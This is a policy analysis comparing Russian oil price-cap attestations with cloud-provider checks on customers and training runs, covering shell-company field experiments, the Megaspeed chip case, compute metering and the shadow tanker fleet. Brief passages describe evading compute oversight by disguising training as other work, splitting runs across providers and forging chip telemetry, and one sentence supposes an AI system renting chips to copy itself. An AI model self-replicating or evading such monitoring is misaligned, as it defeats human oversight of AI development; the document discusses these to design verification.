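Attestations can be useful even if some are false. Johnson and Wolfram argue that requiring a statement for every voyage and a breakdown of every cost lowers the price Russia receives, because coalition firms charge for the extra paperwork and the risk of a penalty.

The records can also help an investigator years later. A signed statement identifies someone who vouched for the price, and giving a false one is an offence in Britain regardless of the oil's actual price. If former business partners fall out and produce their bank records in court, officials can compare the payments with the trader's signed statement.

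The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, seems to have taken a similar view. According to the parliamentary inquiry chair's summary, the institute's evidence was that firms were breaching the cap "left and right". But *‘Leaky’ Russia oil price cap being ‘breached left and right’*, in Lloyd’s List, reports that the institute thought the cap was working better than sceptics suggested.

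Paperwork also drives honest firms away. Hardaker said that complexity, record-keeping and reporting demands had put insurers off, and that they had almost no interest left in Russian oil. Cargoes that avoid coalition services leave no attestations to examine, and Johnson and Wolfram accept that stricter rules give Russia more reason to avoid those services.

The paper trail also tends to end with a trader in Dubai or Hong Kong. OFSI can pass its findings to the British foreign ministry, and a government can sanction the trader, but Chatham House warns that obscure intermediaries are easy to create and shut down. Craig Kennedy proposed an approved list of traders, which would help because only companies with a reputation to lose could sign attestations. Johnson and Wolfram note that the US Treasury has traditionally opposed such lists. Without one, attestations constrain firms with offices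 and assets in coalition countries more than the traders best placed to lie.

### How common fraud is

No reliable figure exists for the share of attestations that are false. Bronze told Parliament that a lot of oil had probably moved above the cap in 2023, "potentially with forged or misstated documents", but he called the evidence circumstantial.

The number of known cases is a poor guide to the total number of frauds, because nobody knows what share officials detect. Eight cases could mean that officials caught 80% of 10 frauds or 1% of 800. The public also hears of only some detected cases, because OFSI can end a case with a warning.

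The detected cases are unlikely to be typical either. The U.S. Treasury recommends extra checks when market prices exceed the cap or a trader hides its owners, so cautious firms will look hardest at those cargoes. Frauds that inflate freight charges are probably under-represented among detected cases because all the documents may be genuine.

The rate must also change with the oil price. A seller of Urals crude had no reason to lie in March 2023, when the market price was below the cap, but had a strong reason in October 2026, when it was twice the European cap. Tankers outside the shadow fleet carried cargoes that month, some of which may have travelled under a licence or gone to a related buyer at the capped price. For most of the other cargoes, false prices are a more likely explanation than inflated freight bills, because hiding the gap between the market price and the cap would have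 meant adding about 47 dollars a barrel to the freight bill.

A government could reliably estimate the share of false statements by choosing cargoes at random and demanding the bank and freight records for each. If 30 out of 200 statements proved false, the true share would probably be between 10% and 20%. Many of the records are outside the coalition, and a trader in Dubai could ignore a request from London. But OFSI expects British firms to stop serving a cargo if the trader refuses to supply the information the rules require.

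## What a cloud provider can find out about its customer

The insurer of a Russian oil cargo lacks one important fact, the price, but a cloud provider with a know-your-customer (KYC) duty needs several facts about its customer, some of them much harder to confirm than others.

| Fact | What the customer can show | Who can confirm it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Certificate of incorporation | The company registry | The company may be an empty shell |
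| Beneficial owner | Ownership chart, owner's passport | Registries and banks, in part | A stand-in may pose as the owner |
| Location | Address, lease, login records | The provider, by visiting | Software can disguise where a user logs in |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Group accounts, board minutes | Auditors, tax offices, stock exchanges | A private group can keep a nominal head office abroad |
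| Stated purpose | Signed description of the work | Nobody at sign-up | The customer may lie or change its plans |

A registry can confirm in minutes that a company exists, but that proves little, because anyone can buy a shell company, one with no real business, for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, as Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) note in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* Registers of beneficial owners were not much more reliable at the time. Nobody had to prove an entry in the British register, which included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Britain has since introduced identity checks.

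A cloud provider can confirm that a company director's passport is genuine and still learn nothing about who owns the company. Many companies have nominee directors, professional stand-ins who may not know who the owner is.

Whether BIS's November 2026 rule applies depends on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Auditors and stock exchanges can confirm that location for a listed group, but a private group may have its head office in Singapore on paper while its managers work in Shenzhen.

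A provider relies largely on the customer for information about the customer's plans and precautions. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) expected the proposed American rule to require customers to report their own safety testing and past security breaches.

Egan and Heim also raise the possibility that the customer is an AI system renting chips to copy itself. They want providers to make sure that a legitimate legal entity is behind the account. A shell company bought online might pass that test, so the provider would also have to identify a responsible person.

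### Who is behind a reseller

Suppose an operator in Singapore owns 10,000 H100s in a rented building in Malaysia. It rents 4,000 of them to a reseller in Hong Kong, which rents them to a second reseller in Dubai, which rents them to a developer in Shanghai.

The landlord in Malaysia knows the operator's name and how much electricity the building uses. The operator knows the Hong Kong company, which pays the operator's bills and may route all the traffic through its own servers. The Hong Kong company knows the Dubai company, and only the Dubai company knows the developer. Every contract in the chain can be accurate, and every company can have checked its own customer's identity, without the operator learning who the developer is.

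BIS's rule covers indirect access, so the operator needs to know about the developer in Shanghai. It could ask the Hong Kong reseller for a signed statement about the final user, but the reseller would rely on a statement from the company in Dubai, much as an oil insurer relies on a shipowner who relies on a trader. Resellers also have a legitimate reason to keep the developer's name secret, since an operator that knew it could offer the developer a lower price and cut them out.

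### Researchers posing as customers

The best evidence on identity checks comes from experiments by political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman. In 2010 and 2011, their team posed as 21 invented consultants and emailed almost 3,800 firms that set up companies for clients. The consultants gave common reasons for wanting a company, such as lower taxes and confidentiality, and asked what the company would cost and which identity documents they would need. Under international standards, each firm should have identified the company's real owner.

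Findley and colleagues sent 7,146 requests to firms that set up companies, and 39% got a reply. Of the firms that replied, 22% wanted no identity document. A customer would have had to approach about 11 firms on average to be offered an untraceable company. In offshore centres it would have taken more than 25, compared with about 10 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. American firms rarely answered, but 274 of the 660 replies from the United States offered a company without asking for any identification.

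A country's laws were a poor guide to how its firms behaved. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared the behaviour of 1,639 firms in 176 countries with three official ratings of national rules against money laundering. Even the most informative rating explained less than 4% of the variation in firms' behaviour.

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 requests. Of all requests, 10% produced an offer without identification, compared with 8.7% a decade earlier. The increase may only reflect differences between the two samples of firms, but a decade of stricter rules had produced no visible improvement.

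The researchers also varied the wording at random to see what made firms more careful. *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2013) found that mentioning possible legal penalties made firms less likely to reply and less likely to ask for the proper documents. A larger study, *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2015), found that hints of terrorism or a reference to the US tax authority reduced both offers of anonymous companies and compliance with the rules. Offering to pay extra also reduced compliance, while citing international law had no significant effect. Many firms apparently ignored customers who seemed risky, although the rules required them to check more closely.

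Banks are bigger than these firms and face much larger fines. To test them, the researchers registered real companies in several countries and requested accounts from about 5,000 banks and branches around the world. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) reports 15,563 requests and a reply rate of 23%. Some requests came from low-risk companies in Australia or New Zealand, and others from companies in places that regulators' manuals classify as risky, such as Papua New Guinea.

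The differences had little effect. Neither mentioning penalties nor raising the company's stated business from 500,000 dollars to 30 million significantly changed the replies. Banks refused more often when the customer demanded secrecy or came from Pakistan, which the researchers had chosen to suggest a risk of terrorist financing. But they did not ask the riskier customers for more proof. About a third of the replies that requested identity documents did not specify that they had to be the owner's, so the representative who wrote the email could have sent their own.

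Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) reached the same conclusion in the published version, *Banking bad?* They suggest that banks follow fixed routines, and that checking for a passport copy is easier to make routine than judging whether a particular company makes sense.

These experiments tested only what firms wrote by email. A bank might ask for more before it opened the account, and most of the failures to reply had little to do with risk, since about three-quarters of banks had also ignored a harmless test question. But official inspections found similar failings. *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2020) cites a 2011 survey by the British regulator in which a third of banks had not established who really owned corporate accounts, even where the risk of money laundering was very high. Some bankers excused missing checks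 by saying that the customers were "very nice".

The preparations for the bank experiment also showed that a login address is weak evidence of where a user is. The researchers wrote through virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country, and in a preliminary test this did not significantly reduce replies.

### Fewer and larger customers

A cloud provider should be able to investigate its largest customers more thoroughly than a seller of shell companies investigates its buyers. A firm that sells a shell company for 1,000 dollars cannot spend much on checking the buyer, whereas a developer that rents 10,000 H100s for a year at 2 dollars an hour each pays its provider 175 million dollars. There cannot be many such developers, because the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents would make only 2,000 clusters of that size, even if every chip were for rent. A provider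 can therefore afford to visit each of these customers' head offices, read their audited accounts and hire an investigator.

The same 175 million dollars gives the provider a reason not to check its customer too closely. Banks in the experiment did not favour the richer companies, but this offers limited reassurance, because a business with a turnover of 30 million dollars brings a bank only modest fees. Senior managers are also likely to negotiate a very large cloud contract themselves, so the outcome depends less on a fixed routine and more on their judgement or greed.

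Resellers are more like the firms that sold shell companies than Amazon or Microsoft are. Many are small, they are easy to start, and most countries don't legally require them to identify their customers. The 22% figure is therefore a better warning about resellers than about the large providers.

### What Nvidia knew about Megaspeed

Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on cloud providers. The best recent evidence of how the AI industry checks a large customer is the case of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed bought chips and rented out computing power, so Nvidia had to vet Megaspeed, which in turn had to vet its own customers.

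Megaspeed grew out of a Chinese gaming business and took its present name in Singapore after a spin-off, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. In less than three years it became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. American investigators are looking into whether Megaspeed moved chips into China without a licence and whether it is in practice a Chinese company despite being registered in Singapore, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg.

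Megaspeed supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). American export rules mostly allowed that until November 2026, so having Chinese customers does not settle either question.

The number of chips is more troubling. Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia found when it checked the company's data centres, according to a Bloomberg report that Ben's Bites relays in *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. The missing chips could be in China, but they could also be in a warehouse or at a site Nvidia did not visit.

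The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments reported by ABC News. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, its former chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

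The New York Times first reported the inquiry in October 2025, according to Investing.com's *Nvidia supplier Megaspeed under U.S. scrutiny for China ties* (2025). *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, World Trade Scanner's summary of the newspaper's findings, reports that Nvidia said its checks had found no illegal diversion and that it considered Megaspeed a non-Chinese company headquartered in Singapore. By then Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, perhaps as a precaution. The date that matters most for judging Nvidia, when its staff first noticed too few chips, is not public.

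In November 2026 the US put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which requires reasonable grounds for suspicion but not a conviction. Singapore is investigating "potential false declarations" about servers that passed through the country to Malaysia. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the police had released Huang because they had no basis for prosecution, but that the investigation of the company continued (AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026)).

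Megaspeed says it complies with export controls and that it cooperated with the inspections. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). No court has found that Megaspeed diverted any chips. The purchases, the Chinese customers and the inspections are well documented, but the diversion and the hidden Chinese control are still allegations.

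A careful census could show where the chips are now, but not who controls Megaspeed. A supplier that checked only its legal identity would have found a genuine Singapore company.

### Proof, liability and the safe harbour

False oil attestations are most useful to a trader when the insurer has nothing to compare them with and the trader has little to lose by lying. A cloud provider can assess each customer statement in the same way. It can accept the customer's figure for chip-hours because it can check that figure against its own meters. For the identity of the final user and beneficial owner, and the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters, it should seek evidence from someone outside the deal, such as an auditor, a tax office or a bank that has already identified the owner. A supplier that depends on knowing where its chips are should count them rather than rely on a customer's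 statement.

A customer's statement of purpose is worth collecting, even though nobody can prove it in advance, because it gives the provider a reason to end the contract if the customer does something else. It may also support a prosecution. In a separate server case in 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud under a law that allows up to 20 years in prison (Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam* (2025)). A customer in Singapore therefore risks more by lying than an oil trader in a country that does not enforce the cap.

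Resellers make liability harder to assign. If only the Dubai reseller is liable for hiding the developer in Shanghai, it can close down and reopen under another name, as obscure oil traders can. If the Singapore operator is liable for every lie in the chain, however careful it was, it may refuse all resellers and many foreign customers. Incorporation firms reacted similarly to emails that mentioned penalties.

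A sensible division would make each reseller responsible for checking its own customers and the operator responsible for knowing the final user of any large block of chips. The operator has assets that a court can seize, and it can switch the chips off. For blocks above a set size, it could require a direct contract with the developer and pay the reseller a commission, which would remove the reseller's legitimate reason for secrecy. An oil insurer, by contrast, cannot make the refinery buy directly from Rosneft.

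The safe harbour should protect an operator that made these checks but accepted a convincing forgery. Ownership can change after the contract begins, so the protection should lapse after perhaps a year unless the operator repeats the checks, and sooner if the customer changes owners or greatly increases its order. The coalition came to a similar conclusion about oil insurance, and replaced the annual promise in policies with a statement for each voyage.

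The protection should also end if the operator learns of a serious contradiction and does not resolve it within, say, 30 days. An insurer has good reason not to abandon a tanker at sea, but a cloud provider can usually save a customer's work and suspend the account without endangering anyone.

This last condition could discourage suppliers from checking their customers' chips. If Nvidia would lose the safe harbour by finding too few chips at Megaspeed, it would be safer for Nvidia not to count them. The rule would therefore have to require suppliers to count the chips at large customers, and withhold the safe harbour from any supplier that didn't.

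### Cost and privacy

An identity check can cost more than the computing a small customer buys, and the 2024 American proposal covered small customers too. A 50-dollar check, for example, would cost more than ten hours on a single H100. Cost is a weak objection to checking large customers, since a 50,000-dollar investigation would add less than half a percent to the cost of the 14-million-dollar training run described earlier. Egan and Heim wanted a high threshold for this reason, although if it is too high, a developer can more easily stay under it by dividing its order among several shell companies. Providers would still need a cheap way to notice small accounts that share an owner or a source of payment.

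The experiments suggest that firms under pressure may turn away honest customers from countries with a bad reputation. A regulator could reduce this harm by certifying developers itself, so that a small company in Bangladesh would not have to convince every provider separately.

On privacy, Egan and Heim argue that providers already know how much computing each customer uses, so a rule based on that figure takes nothing new from the customer. This only partly answers the concern, because providers hold usage data for billing, and passing it to a government is a different use. A KYC rule would also add passports and ownership records, which hackers might steal, and the 2024 proposal covered information about the model and the customer's security too.

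Foreign governments also worry that the data would go to Washington. According to Allison and Triolo, French AI experts warned that the American plan threatened trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Some allies dislike that the US government could order a provider to cut off their companies without explaining how it had decided.

Allison and Triolo suggest that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information with each other. The cloud provider would only confirm that the developer had filed its report, for which it would need little more than a receipt from the developer's government. A French developer could then keep the details of its model from American officials, but the provider would still have to establish that the developer was French.

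## What a cloud provider can find out about a training run

A cloud provider owns the machines used in a training run and bills for their use, so it is well placed to check a rule that limits the amount of computing in the run. Its position is closer to that of an oil trader, who sees a cargo's price in the contract, than to that of an insurer, who has to rely on what others report. If the rule concerns what the developer did with the model, such as testing it for dangerous abilities, the provider also has to rely mostly on what others report.

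### What the provider already records

Heim and colleagues studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed six providers in 2023 and 2024 to learn which records they keep.

| Record | Does the provider have it? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer could have done |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the machines are busy and working together |
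| Activity of each chip and its memory | Some providers do | A closer estimate of the computing done |
| Code, training data and settings | Normally no | Which model the customer is training, and how |

Customers can hardly alter the billing records. Network records help to establish whether two groups of machines could have worked on the same model.

According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an advantage of rules written in FLOP is that a provider can check them without seeing the code or data, while checking rules about a model's abilities may require access to the developer's secrets.

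### From chip-hours to FLOP

The billing records give an upper bound on a customer's computing:

maximum FLOP = number of chips × top speed × seconds

Multiplying the result by utilisation, the share of top speed that the chips actually reach, gives a more realistic estimate.

Suppose a customer rents 4,000 H100s for 60 days. At top speed on 16-bit numbers, the chips could perform 2.1 × 10^25 operations. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 8 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The provider would need readings from the chips to tell which side of the threshold the customer was on. It would also have to allow for the customer using 8-bit numbers, which would double the maximum to 4.1 × 10^25.

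If the customer had kept the chips for only 12 days, the maximum would be 8 × 10^24 even with 8-bit numbers. The provider could then rule out a run above the threshold on its own machines without knowing anything about the work. A high total would not prove that such a run took place, because the customer may have trained ten small models or none.

Under a high threshold, few customers rent enough chips to need a closer look. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. That seems too high, since about 38,000 would be enough at the H100's rated speed and the same utilisation, but either number is far more than an ordinary customer rents.

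### Telling training from inference

A customer with 4,000 chips may be running inference, which means using a finished model to answer questions. In inference, data only passes forward through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and then updates the parameters.

These steps are visible in a data centre's power use. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in unison, so their electricity demand peaks together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites cloud data in which training left about 3% of the power capacity spare, compared with about 21% for inference.

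Heim and colleagues cite an earlier classifier that identified which of ten kinds of model an AI workload came from with 95% accuracy. They warn that a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Newer classifiers do somewhat better. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected the readings once a second during about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and misclassified about 3% of the other work as training.

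In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a close relative of the H100, and recorded five-second samples. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not been trained on.

A 3% error rate can produce mostly false alarms if few customers are training. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 customers, of whom 20 are training. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, the classifier would flag all 20 and also about 30 of the other 980. Checking each customer many times would remove random errors, but a customer whose work resembles training would trigger a false alarm every time. The provider should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions and compare the readings with the customer's declared purpose.

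Neither experiment involved a frontier training run. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one. Larger runs may be easier to recognise because the chips exchange a lot of data, and Rahman and Tajdari detected training on several chips more reliably than on one. Customers can also disguise training as other work. This reduced detection to between 43% and 87% in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest tests, though disguises usually make training slower.

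In reinforcement learning, now a major stage of training, a model produces many answers and learns from the results, so much of the computing is inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the boundary between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation.

### How hardware attestation works

A provider can usually trust its readings of a customer's chips because the customer doesn't control the software that collects them. A regulator has less reason to trust the readings if the provider is also the developer. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator that controls the software can forge the readings. Their external probe avoids that problem, but an inspector would need physical access to the machines and would probably have to monitor them on site.

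Hardware attestation is an attempt to make the chip's own report trustworthy. It typically works as follows:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip and certifies a matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, trusted hardware computes a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The provider or regulator sends a random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
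4. The hardware uses the secret key to sign the number, the fingerprint and any readings.
5. The provider or regulator checks the signature with the public key and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.

A successful check shows that a genuine chip is running approved software. Anything else it proves depends on what that software does. Approved metering software could count the operations in a training run. Heim and colleagues also suggest that a customer could prove that it had run a particular safety test, or had not used a particular dataset, without revealing the model or the data. But the proof covers only the chips that take part, so it can't rule out further training on other chips, and it can't show that the safety test was a good one.

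The H100 and many data-centre processors have a protected area for private computing, which large providers already offered to customers in 2026. Customers usually use it to keep their code and data secret from the provider, so the provider may learn less about a training run unless a rule requires the customer to disclose certain facts.

Proofs about large training runs were much less mature. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that chips would need to meter their computing activity. Rahman and Tajdari list three further requirements: readings that the operator cannot tamper with, a secure channel to the inspector and protection for the monitoring software. One ambitious design would let chips prove that certain operations had not taken place, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes it as still at an early stage. A government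 writing a rule in 2026 could therefore ask for proof of a chip's identity and software, but could not yet rely on proof of everything a developer did during training.

Hardware attestation depends less on the customer's honesty than a signed statement does, but it covers far fewer facts and leaves a court with nobody to punish if it is wrong. It also relies on the manufacturer's key staying secret and the approved software working properly. A sensible rule would use both, with the developer signing a statement of the run's purpose and the hardware confirming how much computing it used.

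### Work divided among providers

Even with perfect meters, a provider can measure only its own share of a training run. If a developer splits a run of 10^25 FLOP equally among five providers, each records 2 × 10^24 FLOP and has no reason to report it.

Heim and colleagues argue that a threshold just above the largest existing runs would make it difficult for a developer to stay below it by splitting a run among providers. A new generation of models has usually needed about ten times as much computing as the last, so the developer would have to find more than ten providers with very large clusters. The argument is weaker for a run only slightly above the threshold, because two providers could share it.

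Providers can partly solve the problem by recording a customer's computing speed as well as its total computation. A customer that uses 10,000 H100s for five days performs only 1.7 × 10^24 operations at 40% utilisation, but at that speed it would reach 10^25 in 29 days. BIS's limit of 12 million TPP also applies to computing speed. A rule could require a report on any customer with a cluster that fast, no matter how briefly the customer used it.

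Somebody still has to add up a customer's use across providers. Providers could share their records, but that would reveal customers' plans to competitors, and Heim and colleagues warn of possible conflicts with competition law. It would be simpler for each provider to report its largest customers' chip-hours to a regulator. The total would be correct only if the providers had identified their customers' beneficial owners. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) goes further and advises inspectors to assume that all of a provider's customers might be working together.

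### Safety tests and the use of models

Usage records do not show whether a developer has tested its model for safety. To test a finished model, the developer gives it questions or tasks and examines the answers, which looks the same in the records as ordinary inference. A provider cannot tell from power readings whether the questions were about a dangerous subject such as biological weapons.

An auditor inside the company can learn much more than a cloud provider can. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to verify the company's safety practices and report incidents. Their access to systems and data would be comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors.

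Rules on how a developer uses a model raise the same difficulty. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how much computing they use for serving customers, making models more capable and other research, and that an independent auditor verify the figures. A cloud provider could confirm the total, but it could not tell whether an experiment was meant to make a model more capable or safer.

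### How better algorithms weaken a threshold

A FLOP threshold restricts the computing that goes into a model, although the danger comes from what the model can do. Egan and Heim wanted the threshold reviewed regularly because better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given capability. Several studies have estimated how fast this is happening.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined scores from 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of ability. They compared the models' abilities with the computing power used to train them. Their central estimate is that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls sixfold each year, but the plausible range runs from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction.

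Other estimates are lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 in which the computing required halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two- to six-fold a year. The table applies three of these rates to a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today.

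| Yearly gain | FLOP needed a year later | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| 2.7-fold | 3.7 × 10^25 | 28 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 15 months |

At the sixfold rate, a result that took 100,000 H100s 29 days would take about 17,000 chips for the same 29 days a year later, and 2,800 the year after that. Many more providers own 2,800 of these chips than own 100,000. But small developers may not benefit this quickly, because *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that most of the gain up to 2023 came from improvements whose benefit depends on the scale of training.

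Anthropic said in December 2026 that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of those models had advanced the frontier of AI, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that relying only on a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models. Anthropic had supported that figure as a starting point in a California law, but since June it has recommended 10^25.

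A lower threshold would catch more of these models, but it would also apply to more customers and make a run easier to divide among providers. One alternative is to measure the model itself. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist to base limits partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. This measure is closer to ability than FLOP is, but it leaves out what the model gains from reinforcement learning. A cloud provider could not get this measurement from its own meters, so the developer or an auditor would have to supply it.

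### Which rules a provider could check

| Rule on training | What the provider can check alone | What requires someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Report large runs | Whether a large customer has a receipt for its report | A regulator must add up use across providers |
| Get a licence | Whether the licence is genuine and covers the computing used | A regulator must judge the planned run |
| Stay below a ceiling on compute | The maximum computing on its own machines | A regulator must add up use across providers |
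| Pass a safety test | Whether the developer has a certificate | An auditor must run or observe the test |
| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Very little | An auditor must see how the developer uses the model |

For the first three rules, a provider should have a safe harbour only if it checks the customer's documents against its own meter readings. For the last two, it can do little more than refuse to serve developers who lack an auditor's certificate.

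A provider could enforce only one kind of limit entirely by itself, a limit on how many chips a customer may rent from it and for how long. This would be easy to check but, like BIS's limit, it would apply to protein research as well as AI training.

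## The tanker fleet that does without Western services

A condition on a service stops working once the people it targets can replace the service. Since 2022 Russia has shifted most of its crude to tankers with no Western owner or insurer, so it can sell that oil at any price without breaking the cap.

### Lawful ships and false papers

The KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) counts a tanker as part of the shadow fleet if its registered owner, manager and flag have no links to the coalition and no club in the International Group insures it. A ship can meet this definition without breaking any law. One example is a Chinese-owned tanker with Russian insurance that carries oil from Primorsk to China.

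The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, agreed on a different definition in December 2023. According to *Russian shadow fleet*, it covers ships "engaged in illegal operations" to avoid sanctions, safety rules or insurance costs. This definition depends on a ship's conduct, such as showing a port a forged insurance certificate or broadcasting a false position to hide where the cargo came from. False registration has become rare. By Wickenden's count, falsely flagged tankers carried only 3% of the oil the shadow fleet delivered in October 2026.

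The KSE Institute's definition of the shadow fleet excludes a Greek tanker carrying oil under a false attestation, even though the trader has broken the rule. The size of the fleet therefore measures how much oil has left the cap's reach, but is a poor measure of how many people are cheating.

### How many ships, and how much oil

Published counts of the shadow fleet range from fewer than 100 ships to more than 1,300. The lowest counts cover a single month, so they miss ships that are sailing back empty or waiting for a cargo. The KSE Institute found 184 shadow tankers among the 285 that carried Russian oil in October 2026, and the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Activity of the rf's «Shadow Fleet»* (2025) counted 92 "core" shadow tankers leaving Russian ports in November 2025.

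The highest counts include ships that carry Iranian or Venezuelan oil. The shipbroker BRS estimated that 1,150 ships worldwide were carrying sanctioned oil in October 2025, according to S&P Global. The maritime finance company Shipfinex reports that a Ukrainian government catalogue listed 1,337 ships in February 2026. Shipfinex puts the fleet at just over 600 ships at the end of 2022 and at 1,100 to 1,400 a year later. If those figures are comparable, which is doubtful, the fleet roughly doubled in the cap's first year and has grown little since.

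The shadow fleet's share of Russia's oil exports is more informative. Before the sanctions, more than 80% of Russia's seaborne oil exports relied on Western services, so less than 20% did without them, according to *The Dynamics of Evasion* (Cardoso, Salant and Daubanes, 2025). *Why the G7 Oil Price Cap Failed*, which uses records of 25,399 cargoes, puts the shadow fleet's share at 40.5% before the war and 62.6% in 2024. The starting figures differ too much for the two papers to be using the same definition, but both papers show a large increase.

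The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air distinguishes shadow tankers sanctioned by any government from unsanctioned ones. Its crude figures for October 2025 come from Katinas and Raghunandan (2025), those for November 2025 from Raghunandan and Katinas (2025), *November 2025 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, and those for August 2026 from Wickenden and Levi (2026), *August 2026 monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*.

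| Month | Sanctioned shadow tankers | Other shadow tankers | Tankers with coalition owners or insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 44% | 18% | 38% |
| November 2025 | 65% | 7% | 27% |
| August 2026 | 61% | 5% | 34% |

The shadow fleet's share of crude has thus mostly stayed between 60% and 80% for the past year, depending on the month and the source. In January 2026, tankers insured by the International Group carried 20% of Russia's crude but 74% of its refined products, according to *Russian Oil Tracker* (Dodonov, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2026). The $100 cap on diesel may have given sellers less reason to avoid Western ships.

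### What an old tanker earns

A tanker that carries 700,000 barrels eight times a year moves 5.6 million barrels. If the market price at the Russian port is 10 dollars a barrel above the cap, selling that oil outside the cap brings in an extra 56 million dollars a year before costs. Eight voyages is a fair average for a mix of routes. A round trip from Primorsk to Gujarat takes about two months, so a tanker that sailed only that route would make six voyages a year and bring in an extra 42 million dollars.

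A roughly 15-year-old tanker of this size cost very roughly 35 million dollars in 2023, after demand from the Russian trade had pushed prices up. The table uses that price throughout, with an assumed extra cost of 5 dollars a barrel for insurance, delays and higher crew pay when sailing without Western services. The larger gaps are roughly those between Urals and the European cap in November and October 2026.

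| Gap between market price and cap | Extra income per voyage | Extra income per year, after costs | Time to recover the price of the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $7 million | $28 million | 15 months |
| $20 | $14 million | $84 million | 5 months |
| $47 | $33 million | $235 million | 2 months |

The purchase price adds little to the cost per barrel. Spread over five years at 15% interest, 35 million dollars comes to about 10.4 million a year, or less than 2 dollars a barrel. On these assumptions, buying the ship is profitable if the gap is expected to stay above about 7 dollars.

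The shipowner and the oil company have to share this income. When the seller has few other ships to choose from, the owner can charge a high freight rate, so some of what Russia gains by avoiding the cap goes to shipowners in Dubai or Hong Kong.

### A model of evasion

Cardoso and colleagues built a model in which Russia decides every three months how much to add to its tanker fleet. It can use Western services and sell oil at the capped price, or use its own tankers and sell at the world price minus 15 dollars a barrel for longer voyages, worse insurance and other costs. Its own tankers have limited capacity, and adding ships quickly raises the cost of each one.

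As long as Russia still sells some oil at the cap, one more barrel of tanker capacity lets it move one barrel from the capped price to the higher one. Each quarter, Russia therefore buys ships until

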